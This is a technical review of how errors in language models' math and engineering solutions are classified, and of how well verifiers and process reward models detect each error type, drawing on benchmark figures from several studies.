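Liang and colleagues sort errors in answers into three types. A logic error is setting up the wrong expression. A computing error is evaluating a correct expression wrongly or making a faulty step in a program. Expression errors are mostly incomplete or unclear answers. In the notebook problem, "25% of 48 is 14 dollars" would be a computing error and "25% off means 25 dollars off" a logic error, so this scheme has no separate category for conceptual errors. Annotators agreed more about computing errors on easy questions (0.91) than on hard ones (0.70). For logic errors, agreement was similar on easy and hard questions (0.80 and 0.78).

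The engineering experts worked down a list of error types, from hallucinations and wrong setups to calculation errors, and chose the first type that applied. An answer with both a wrong formula and a wrong sum therefore counts as a formula error, even if the wrong sum appears earlier in the answer.

Samineni and colleagues argue that older lists of error types, including the nine in EIC-Math, overlap too much. They use four tags instead:

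- *False premise*: the solver misreads the problem, ignores part of it or assumes something it doesn't say.
- *False rule*: the solver uses the wrong operation, draws an invalid conclusion or leaves out a necessary step. For example, 80 students like basketball, 60 like chess and 40 like both, and the solver adds 80 and 60 to find how many like either.
- *Calculator error*: the arithmetic itself is wrong, as in "one-third of 9 = 4".
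- *Format error*: the final answer isn't in the required box.

The first two tags still overlap. "25 dollars off" could be tagged as a false premise, because that tag includes conceptual misunderstandings, or as a false rule, because the solver subtracts the wrong thing.

GPT-4o had to translate each solution into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and then compare the translation with the problem. No theorem prover checks the result, so both the translation and the verdict depend on GPT-4o. The human-labelled test set has 25 solutions for each type of error and 100 without errors. A system that never found an error would be right half the time, so 57.8% accuracy is poor. These tags are too unreliable for comparing error types, and the researchers don't report how often each type occurred.

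### From a fortieth of the errors to two-thirds

Of the 610 wrong answers in MathDebugger, 317 (52%) have a logic error, 232 (38%) a computing error and 61 (10%) an expression error. The researchers left out answers with several independent errors that they couldn't put in order, which may have changed these percentages slightly.

Calculation errors are the most common type for every model in the engineering answers. Three readers classified each wrong answer, and the table counts it under the type that most of them chose.

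| Type | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 | 87 |
| Formula or principle | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 23 |
| Setup or assumption | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Sign or direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Hallucination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No error after all | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 39 | 39 | 40 | 137 |

Calculation errors make up 67% of the answers, excluding the seven with no error. The tie-breaking rule favours the other types, so this figure would be higher if the experts had recorded every error.

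Gull and colleagues count hallucinations, wrong setups and wrong formulas as conceptual errors. These errors account for 8% of the experts' readings on easy problems, 33% on intermediate ones and 34% on advanced ones.

GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B answered without a reasoning phase, and they have the largest shares of calculation errors. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4 mini's score for final answers from 0.852 to 0.969, so it must have removed most of the model's wrong answers. The mix of errors in the remaining wrong answers could be quite different, but the experts didn't read the solutions produced with reasoning on.

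By contrast, only 7 of the 286 labels (2.4%) that ROSCOE's judges gave to GSM8K chains were for arithmetic, compared with 38% in MathDebugger and 67% in engineering. The calculator markup in the GSM8K chains may explain part of the gap, and engineering problems involve more awkward numbers. ROSCOE's total also includes harmless faults such as redundancy, which lowers the arithmetic share. The material and labelling rules differ too much for these figures to give a typical share of arithmetic errors.

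### Flaws behind right answers

All the engineering answers in that table failed an automatic check of the final answer. Solutions that pass such a check have a different mix of errors, as with the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench. Wang and colleagues looked only at solutions that pass, written by Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models for problems from MATH, Omni-MATH and the AIME, an American competition. They give one example of each of their four error types.

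| Type | What the solution does | Why the answer is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in reasoning | Describes seven steps of a counting problem, carries out none of them and announces 245 | The solution gives no clue |
| Logical error | Looks for the largest possible sum of a quadratic's coefficients (ignoring signs) by assuming its values at three points | The assumed values happen to give the largest sum, 17 |
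| Calculation error | Evaluates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318 instead of 3.847 | The problem needs only the whole-number part |
| Conceptual error | Misreads a tower of 24 copies of 24 as a much shorter tower | Both numbers end in 6 |

Wang and colleagues don't say how many solutions fall under each type, but they do say that on harder problems the general-purpose Llama models jumped ahead and made logical errors more often than the math-specialised models. They give this as the main reason even Llama-3.1-70B had a larger share of flawed right answers on the AIME than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model about one-fiftieth its size. Generating more solutions and choosing the best one didn't solve the problem.

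Annotators could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. This rule could exclude many calculation slips, although annotators still counted the cube-root slip in the table, which didn't affect the answer. Any frequencies by type would depend heavily on how annotators applied the rule.

Solutions with correct final answers can still contain arithmetic slips. Gull and colleagues used a program to recompute the calculations that models wrote out, and it flagged at least one error in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model. An expert confirmed 171 of 189 of these flags as real slips. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate and also wrote out the most calculations, about ten per answer compared with three to six for the other models. Many of these slips may be too small to push the final answer outside the allowed margin.

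Such a program can't be used to determine whether arithmetic errors are more common than other errors in solutions that reach the right answer. On 300 separate responses that experts had labelled step by step, the program and a language model together found only 36% of the wrong steps in responses with correct answers.

### How often models caught the natural errors

Liang and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for judging whole answers, with correct answers as the positive class. Since the numbers of correct and wrong answers are known, these two scores are enough to recover the detection rate. Let N be the number of answers, A the accuracy and F the F1 score. The verifier makes M = (1 − A) × N mistakes, and the number of correct answers it passes is

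C = F × M / (2 × (1 − F))

GPT-4o had an accuracy of 80.75% and an F1 of 88.02 on the easy set's 800 answers, which means that it misjudged 154 answers and passed 566 correct ones. The set has 637 correct answers, so GPT-4o wrongly flagged 71 of them. Its other 83 mistakes were wrong answers that it passed, so it caught 80 of the 163 wrong answers.

The next table does the same for other verifiers. The easy questions derive from GSM8K and the hard ones from MATH. All figures are percentages.

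| Verifier | Easy: wrong answers flagged | Easy: correct answers flagged | Hard: wrong answers flagged | Hard: correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 46 | 8 | 49 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 11 | 59 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 52 | 17 | 69 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59 | 19 | 72 | 21 |
| o1 | 60 | 19 | 78 | 21 |
| o3 | 66 | 26 | 79 | 28 |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has the best published accuracy on the easy set (82.4%), although it missed more than half of the wrong answers. A verifier that passed every answer would have scored 79.6%, which is higher than the scores of 14 of the 17 verifiers in the study.

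This also weakens the paper's conclusion that models trained for reasoning are worse at verification than general ones. When checking answers, o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 flagged more of both the correct and the incorrect ones, which lowers accuracy when most answers are correct. But the gap between their rates of flagging incorrect and correct answers is at least as wide as GPT-4o's on the easy set and wider on the hard set.

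The verifiers caught more errors on the hard set, the opposite of the trend in ProcessBench. The models that wrote the answers may have made more obvious mistakes on hard questions. The mix of error types could also differ between the sets, but without detection rates by type, we can't check whether this explains the result.

The closest thing to such rates comes from Liang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 correct the wrong answers and had people judge the corrections.

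| Type of error | Corrected by GPT-4o | Corrected by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 82.4% | 80.3% |
| Computing | 66.4% | 71.2% |
| Expression | 98.5% | 96.5% |

Both models had more trouble with calculation errors than with logic errors. This fits the EIC-Math results, where GPT-4 and GLM-4 missed calculation errors most often, though the errors here come from real model solutions. But a model can detect a wrong sum and still fail to correct it, especially if it is prone to mistakes with the same numbers. Telling the models the error type raised these figures by less than 2 percentage points.

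Naming the error type was harder. When told that an answer was wrong, o3 chose the right type 64% of the time and GPT-4o 58%. Always answering "logic" would have been right 52% of the time. These results also look unreliable. In repeat runs on smaller samples, GPT-4o named only 30% of the types correctly on the easy set and 22% on the hard set. The published scores for Qwen2.5-7B are its four scores for faulty questions in a different order, so someone probably copied them by mistake.

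Models were better at naming the type of fault in a *question*. GPT-4o got 79% right on the easy set, where guessing would get 25%. Models were less reliable at deciding whether a question was faulty at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 76% accurate on each set, where guessing would get 50%. Here too, only correction scores are broken down by type. GPT-4o repaired 49% of questions with missing conditions and 53% of those with contradictions, but over 90% of the unrealistic or badly worded ones. These figures are weak evidence of how well models verify solutions, since the faults were injected into the questions and aren't solution errors.

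Wang and colleagues tested whether three models could recognise right answers with flawed reasoning, using 453 solutions. They found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B struggled, and that GPT-4o's F1 was also unsatisfactory. The prompt asked for only "True" or "False", so the models could not work through the steps in writing. The researchers again treated all four types as one class.

One comparison by error type uses stronger models, but with injected errors. While testing their evaluation methods, Gull and colleagues altered single steps in engineering solutions and showed each step to a language model.

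| Verifier | Wrong rules caught | Wrong arithmetic caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

None of the verifiers flagged any unaltered step, so false alarms don't explain the difference. The order is the reverse of that in EIC-Math, but the conceptual errors here are unusual. In one example, the researchers changed the formula for a hydraulic radius from A / P to P / A but left the numbers alone, so the step still divides A by P and gets the right result. A solver who believed the wrong formula would normally use it and get a wrong number. These altered steps resemble misprints, and a verifier that checks the numbers would probably not flag them.

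### Frontier proofs have labels but no types

Recent models also make errors in long competition proofs, where arithmetic matters less. *Hard2Verify* labels the steps of such proofs but doesn't give error types. Its annotation instructions distinguish between computational and logical validity and list several kinds of logical failure, such as an unfounded leap, a theorem used without its conditions or a missing case, but annotators didn't have to say which kind they had found.

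Pandit and colleagues discuss two errors that Seed-OSS-36B, an open model used as a verifier, failed to catch. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro proves an equality at a single point and then treats it as true everywhere. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 leaves out a case. The researchers found that Seed-OSS-36B repeatedly accepted claims that had too little justification, but they give no counts. It caught 37% of all wrong steps, so it must have missed many other errors whose types are unknown.

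Adding error types to *Hard2Verify* would take less work than classifying all 780 wrong steps. Based on the published percentages, 158 of the 200 proofs contain an error, so at most 158 of those steps are first errors. Many of the rest are probably follow-on steps, which have no natural type. The annotators' comments on these two errors are specific enough to classify them, and similar comments on the other first errors would make the job easier.

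*LSR-Ben* and *AdvancedMathBench* do record types, but for the reasons given earlier they don't fill this gap.

### When a low detection rate matters

A category's effect on the overall detection rate depends on its share of the errors, as in the weighted sum from the first section. GPT-4's rates on EIC-Math are about 68% for calculation errors and 97% on average for the other types. Applying these rates to the three shares of arithmetic errors found above gives an overall detection rate for each share.

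| Source of the share | Calculation errors per 1,000 errors | Calculation errors missed | Other errors missed | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE's GSM8K chains | 24 | 8 | 29 | 96% |
| MathDebugger answers | 380 | 122 | 19 | 86% |
| Engineering answers | 670 | 214 | 10 | 78% |

Improving the verifier's arithmetic would hardly help with the first mix, because most of the errors the verifier misses there are of other types, whereas nearly all the errors it misses in the last mix are calculation errors. These are only illustrations, since rates for injected errors may not apply to natural ones.

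The number of errors a verifier misses also depends on how often the solver makes mistakes. In the engineering study, each model gave 2,250 answers. Claude Sonnet 5 got about 20 wrong and gpt-oss-20b about 335. If the experts' samples are typical, roughly 13 of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers and 150 of gpt-oss-20b's were calculation errors. A verifier that catches 68% of calculation errors would miss about 4 by Claude Sonnet 5 and 48 by gpt-oss-20b.

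False alarms would be the bigger problem for the stronger solver. At the 17% false-alarm rate estimated earlier for GPT-4 on GSM8K, the verifier would flag over 350 of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers while catching most of the 20 wrong ones.

The mix of errors also changes if the solutions have already been filtered. Wang and colleagues note that developers often choose training data by checking only the final answer. This removes most solutions in which a slip made the answer wrong, but keeps many that contain jumps in reasoning or unjustified assumptions. A verifier run after such a check would receive relatively few solutions with serious calculation errors, so its detection rate for missing justification would matter more.

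## Verifiers that check each kind of error separately

A verifier can recompute 25% of 48 without using the details of Maya's order, but it needs the problem statement to detect that her discount is missing. Several groups have therefore built verifiers with a separate check or label for each kind of error. Their results can show whether error categories help, as long as the gains don't come from extra model calls or training data.

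### The step alone, then the step with its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, check each step against only its *premises*, the smallest set of earlier steps that a reader needs to verify it. The method has four stages:

1. **Finding the premises.** A language model reads the problem, the solution so far and the next step, and lists the earlier steps on which the next one relies. The problem itself can also be a premise. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in GSM8K solutions.
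2. **Checking the mathematics.** The model sees only the step, without the problem or the rest of the solution, and looks for wrong results in arithmetic or algebra.
3. **Checking the logic.** The model sees the problem, the premises and the step. It has to assume that the premises are true and decide whether the step follows from them.
4. **Tracing the consequences.** A step that fails either check is a *native error*. A step that passes both but relies on a wrong step is an *accumulation error*, the name for what earlier sections called follow-on steps. A simple program can do this stage.

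The table applies the method to the notebook solution with the arithmetic slip, plus a sixth step for comparison.

| Step | Earlier steps used | Calculation | Follows from premises | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 4 = 48 | None | Right | Yes | Correct |
| 2. The discount applies | None | None | Yes | Correct |
| 3. 25% of 48 is 14 | 1, 2 | Wrong | Yes, apart from the result | Mathematical error |
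| 4. 48 − 14 = 34 | 1, 3 | Right | Yes | Accumulation error |
| 5. 50 − 34 = 16 | 4 | Right | Yes | Accumulation error |
| 6. Without the discount, the change would be 50 − 48 = 2 | 1 | Right | Yes | Correct |

Steps 4 and 5 no longer count as arithmetic errors, and step 6 remains correct because it doesn't depend on step 3.

Hiding the other steps removes distractions, but it could also hide a contradiction. Suppose one step proves that x is positive and a later one derives x = −2 from a different equation. If the later step's premises don't include the earlier result, the logic check can't detect the conflict.

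### Most of the gain is in accumulation errors

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on 607 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, split roughly equally among correct solutions, solutions with natural errors and solutions with errors injected by GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the steps. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with five of the error labels. Accumulation errors make up 741 of the 1,505 wrong steps, so a verifier's detection rate for all wrong steps depends heavily on how it treats them.

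The next table gives the percentage of steps that verifiers labelled correctly in GSM8K solutions with natural errors. For each step, the "full context" verifier used one prompt containing the problem, the whole solution so far and definitions of all the error types.

| Kind of step | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, premises | Llama 3.1 70B, full context | Llama 3.1 70B, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
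| Mathematical or logical error | 48.2 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 75.3 |
| Accumulation error | 13.2 | 44.9 | 12.0 | 57.5 |
| Correct step | 95.8 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 88.8 |

The researchers merged mathematical and logical errors because models often confused them. The results therefore don't show whether the separate checks helped more with arithmetic slips or with faulty logic.

Detection improved most for accumulation errors, but the models didn't necessarily get better at recognising them. The full-context prompt included an instruction to consider only whether the current step was valid, and a step that builds on an earlier error usually is. The new method instead derives the label from the verdicts on other steps. Labels could be derived the same way from the full-context verdicts, but the published comparison doesn't include this.

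The improvement on native errors is harder to dismiss, but it also has several possible causes. The new method uses three model calls per step instead of one, limits the model's context, and splits the verdict into two checks. Testing two separate checks with the full context, or one general check with only the premises, would help distinguish these effects.

In the same study, GPT-4o with the full context labelled 75% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with injected errors, compared with 54% in those with natural errors. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that injected errors give too optimistic a picture. Part of the gap may arise because solutions with injected errors seem to contain more correct steps. Qwen 2.5 7B, which accepted every step of the correct GSM8K solutions, scored 54% on the injected set and 41% on the natural one, about what a verifier would score by accepting nearly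 every step. That 13-point difference is too small to explain all of GPT-4o's 21-point gap.

### How false alarms add up

On correct solutions to MATH problems, the premise method raised GPT-4o's false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 8.2% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 3.8% to 22.1%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate reached 49%.

Tracing can turn one false alarm into several. If a verifier wrongly flagged step 1 in the notebook table, tracing would also label every step that depended on it as an error. In a correct solution, this would produce false alarms on five of the six steps.

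Separate checks also give each correct step more chances to fail. If m checks are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of f, a correct step passes all of them with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. The combined false-alarm rate is therefore

F = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

The last column below is for a five-step solution that fails if any of its 25 checks raises an alarm.

| Rate for one check | Two checks | Five checks | Five checks on each of five steps |
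|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 9.6% | 39.7% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 72.3% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 41.0% | 92.8% |

To keep the combined false-alarm rate for a step at 5%, each of five checks would need a rate of about 1%. Lowering the rate that far would probably make the checks miss more errors.

The extra alarms also inflate detection rates. Suppose the arithmetic check catches 60% of arithmetic slips, and the other four checks can't detect such slips but each have a 5% false-alarm rate. Together the five checks flag 1 − 0.4 × 0.95⁴, or 67%, of the slips. The additional 7 points come from the other four checks' false alarms.

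In practice, checks by the same model tend to agree, so the combined rate is usually lower than the formula predicts. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if any of several checks finds an error. One version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, for up to seven checks. On 1,000 competition proofs, GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate rose from 8.3% with a single check to 15.0%. Seven independent checks at 8.3% would give 45%. (The checks on parts of a proof may also have lower false-alarm rates than the check on the whole.)

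The detection rate rose from about 66% (calculated from the published balanced F1) to 82% without any error categories. A verifier that makes a separate call for each category should therefore be compared with one that makes the same number of general checks. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* also rejects a proof if any run finds an error, and treats the number of runs as a way to trade detection against false alarms.

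Some of these apparent false alarms were real errors that the graders had missed. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 supposedly correct proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten had critical errors, six had minor ones, and the objections to the other four were baseless. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless.

### A list of errors in one prompt

ParaStepVerifier, introduced in *Right Is Not Enough*, gives a critic model a list of errors to look for in each step. The list includes guessing from examples, unsystematic trial and error, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies. With eⱼ = 1 if step i contains error type j and 0 otherwise, the verdict on the step is

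V(sᵢ) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₘ)

A single error makes the product 0, and one failed step makes the whole solution fail. The prompt checks for every error type in one call, although the formula suggests a separate detector for each.

The list omits calculation errors, for the reason given earlier, but the prompt still contains an instruction to reject a step that has one.

The test set, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 competition problems with solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning and recorded the main error type in three rounds of review. Of the 146 problems that ask for an answer, the models got 80.1% right, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. Across all the flawed solutions, the main error was a logical fallacy in 59.8% and guessing in 34.1%. Calculation errors, mishandled inequalities and circular reasoning together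 made up the other 6% or so, so neglecting arithmetic would matter little here, though it would matter much more for the engineering answers in the previous section.

In one calculation error in the set, the solver reaches 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), "simplifies" it to 3 and gets the right final answer, which looks more like a bluff than a slip. A program that substitutes numbers for x would catch this, since the expression equals 7, not 3, when x is 10.

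The researchers tested the list and the step-by-step checking both separately and together. The table gives ordinary F1 scores, with flawed solutions as the positive class.

| Model | Whole solution | Whole solution, with list | Step by step | Step by step, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
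| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

For every model except o1-mini, adding the list to a single prompt helped more than checking the steps one by one. Extra calls can't explain that gain, although the list may lead a model to write more. Step-by-step checking with the list cost about 2.6 times as much as the basic single prompt.

The published figures imply that between 120 and 135 of the 204 solutions are flawed, so a verifier that rejected every solution would get an F1 score between 74 and 80. A higher F1 score on this set could therefore come partly from a tendency to reject more solutions.

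The figures allow a check on this for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 56 problems from OpenMathReasoning, one of the dataset's three sources, have 26 flawed solutions and 30 sound ones. Given these totals, only one pair of whole numbers fits each published F1 score.

| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flawed solutions rejected (of 26) | Sound solutions rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 16 | 9 |
| Whole solution, with list | 22 | 12 |
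| Step by step | 16 | 11 |
| Step by step, with list | 22 | 10 |

The list helped Gemini catch six more flawed solutions, whether it checked step by step or used a single prompt, with little change in false alarms. Step-by-step checking caught no more flawed solutions than the single prompt did. The sample is small, but this looks like better detection rather than indiscriminate flagging.

The list may have helped by telling the model what the annotators, who used nearly the same categories, counted as an error. Without it, a critic model might accept a correct answer that the solver had guessed from a few examples. To test this, the researchers could have described the required standard of proof without naming error types. The scores are grouped by problem source, so they don't show which types of error the list helped the model catch.

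### Two error labels before the score

PathFinder-PRM, the model in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, assesses each step twice. In the first pass, it predicts two yes-or-no labels at the same time, one for mathematical errors and one for consistency errors. In the second, it rereads the step with these labels attached and predicts whether the step is correct. The probability it assigns to "correct" is the step's score.

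The mathematical label covers wrong calculations, misused formulas and false assertions, so it mixes arithmetic slips with conceptual errors. The consistency label covers conflicts with the problem, earlier steps or the relevant area of mathematics. A step can have both kinds of error.

Most of the training data comes from PRM800K. Positive steps get a clean label in both categories and count as correct. Neutral steps also get two clean labels but count as incorrect in the second pass, because they don't advance the solution. A language model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 labelled the negative steps, and the researchers discarded cases it labelled as error-free. They added about 55,000 solutions written by a Mistral model, labelled in a similar way. The error categories therefore depend on one model's labels, although humans had identified which PRM800K steps were wrong.

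The ablation compares the PRMScores on PRMBench of three versions trained on the same solutions. The first has both error labels, the second replaces them with a single error label, and the third predicts correctness directly.

| Category | Two error labels | One error label | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 52.1 | 51.7 | 57.9 |
| Circular logic | 65.8 | 62.0 | 66.4 |
| Counterfactual | 73.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
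| Step contradiction | 68.7 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| Domain inconsistency | 66.3 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| Confident hallucination | 75.0 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Missing prerequisite | 61.7 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Deception | 69.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Overall | 67.7 | 67.3 | 64.9 |

The versions with one and two error labels both use two passes, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference between them, which is only 0.4 points overall. Separating the labels helped most with circular logic (3.8 points) and missing prerequisites (1.4 points). It slightly lowered scores for step contradictions and domain inconsistencies, the two categories the consistency label should have helped most.

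Adding the first pass raised the overall score by 2.4 points even with one error label, a larger gain than came from dividing errors into categories. But it lowered the scores for redundancy and circular logic. In training, both error labels mark a redundant step as clean, and having those labels as input may make the second pass more likely to accept the step.

The result is different on ProcessBench, where the average F1 is 69.5 with two labels, 67.0 with one and 67.6 with none, so the categories account for all of the improvement. The gain from two labels over one is largest on the two Olympiad-level sets, at 3.6 and 3.1 points, but the scores don't show which kinds of error it comes from.

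When the PRM guided another model's search for solutions, using two labels instead of one raised average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from the AIME and AMC competition sets, which have only 30 and 40 problems. The scores correspond to six more correct answers in total, and accuracy fell on two of the other four sets.

The training data also had a larger effect than the categories. Adding the Mistral solutions to the PRM800K data raised the ProcessBench average from 65.2 to 69.5 and the PRMBench score from 65.0 to 67.7. Another 150,000 Mistral solutions brought no improvement, which suggests the benefit came from adding a different kind of solution rather than just more data.

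### A separate model for each type

*FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024), an earlier design, separated the checks further by training six PRMs, each to detect one type of error, such as calculation errors, logical inconsistencies, conflicts with the problem or invented facts. Llama-3-70B created the training errors by inserting them into correct solutions.

For comparison, the researchers trained a single PRM on the same 12,000 solutions with plain right-or-wrong labels. When choosing among 64 candidate solutions, the six PRMs together picked a correct answer for 93–94% of GSM8K problems, compared with 89–90% for the single PRM. On MATH, the figures were 57–58% and 54%. Six models can outperform one even without specialising, so extra computation could explain the difference, though extra data can't. Six PRMs trained on the plain labels would have been a better comparison.

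The researchers also tried a single model that predicted all the error types. It detected errors less well than the six separate models, so error labels alone evidently didn't provide the full benefit.

The results by category suggest that different kinds of verifier suit different errors. On injected errors, the specialised PRMs had higher F1 scores than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku for calculation errors and logical inconsistencies. The general models did better on factual errors and invented facts, probably because they had more world knowledge. All of these models are old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

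### Controlled errors as training data

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) controls the type of error without relying on a language model to label it. Chi and Wang start with a verified chain of symbolic reasoning, inject a particular kind of error and recompute every later step from the altered result. A program checks that the altered step doesn't follow from the steps before it, and the chain is then translated into ordinary language. This makes the location of the first error certain, which GPT-4o's labels in PRMBench can't guarantee.

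Training on these pairs of correct and flawed chains improved a PRM's choice among eight solutions to logic problems. Chi and Wang describe the transfer to mathematics as preliminary. The same method could supply equal numbers of each error type at matched positions, making detection rates easier to compare by category, though the errors would still be injected.
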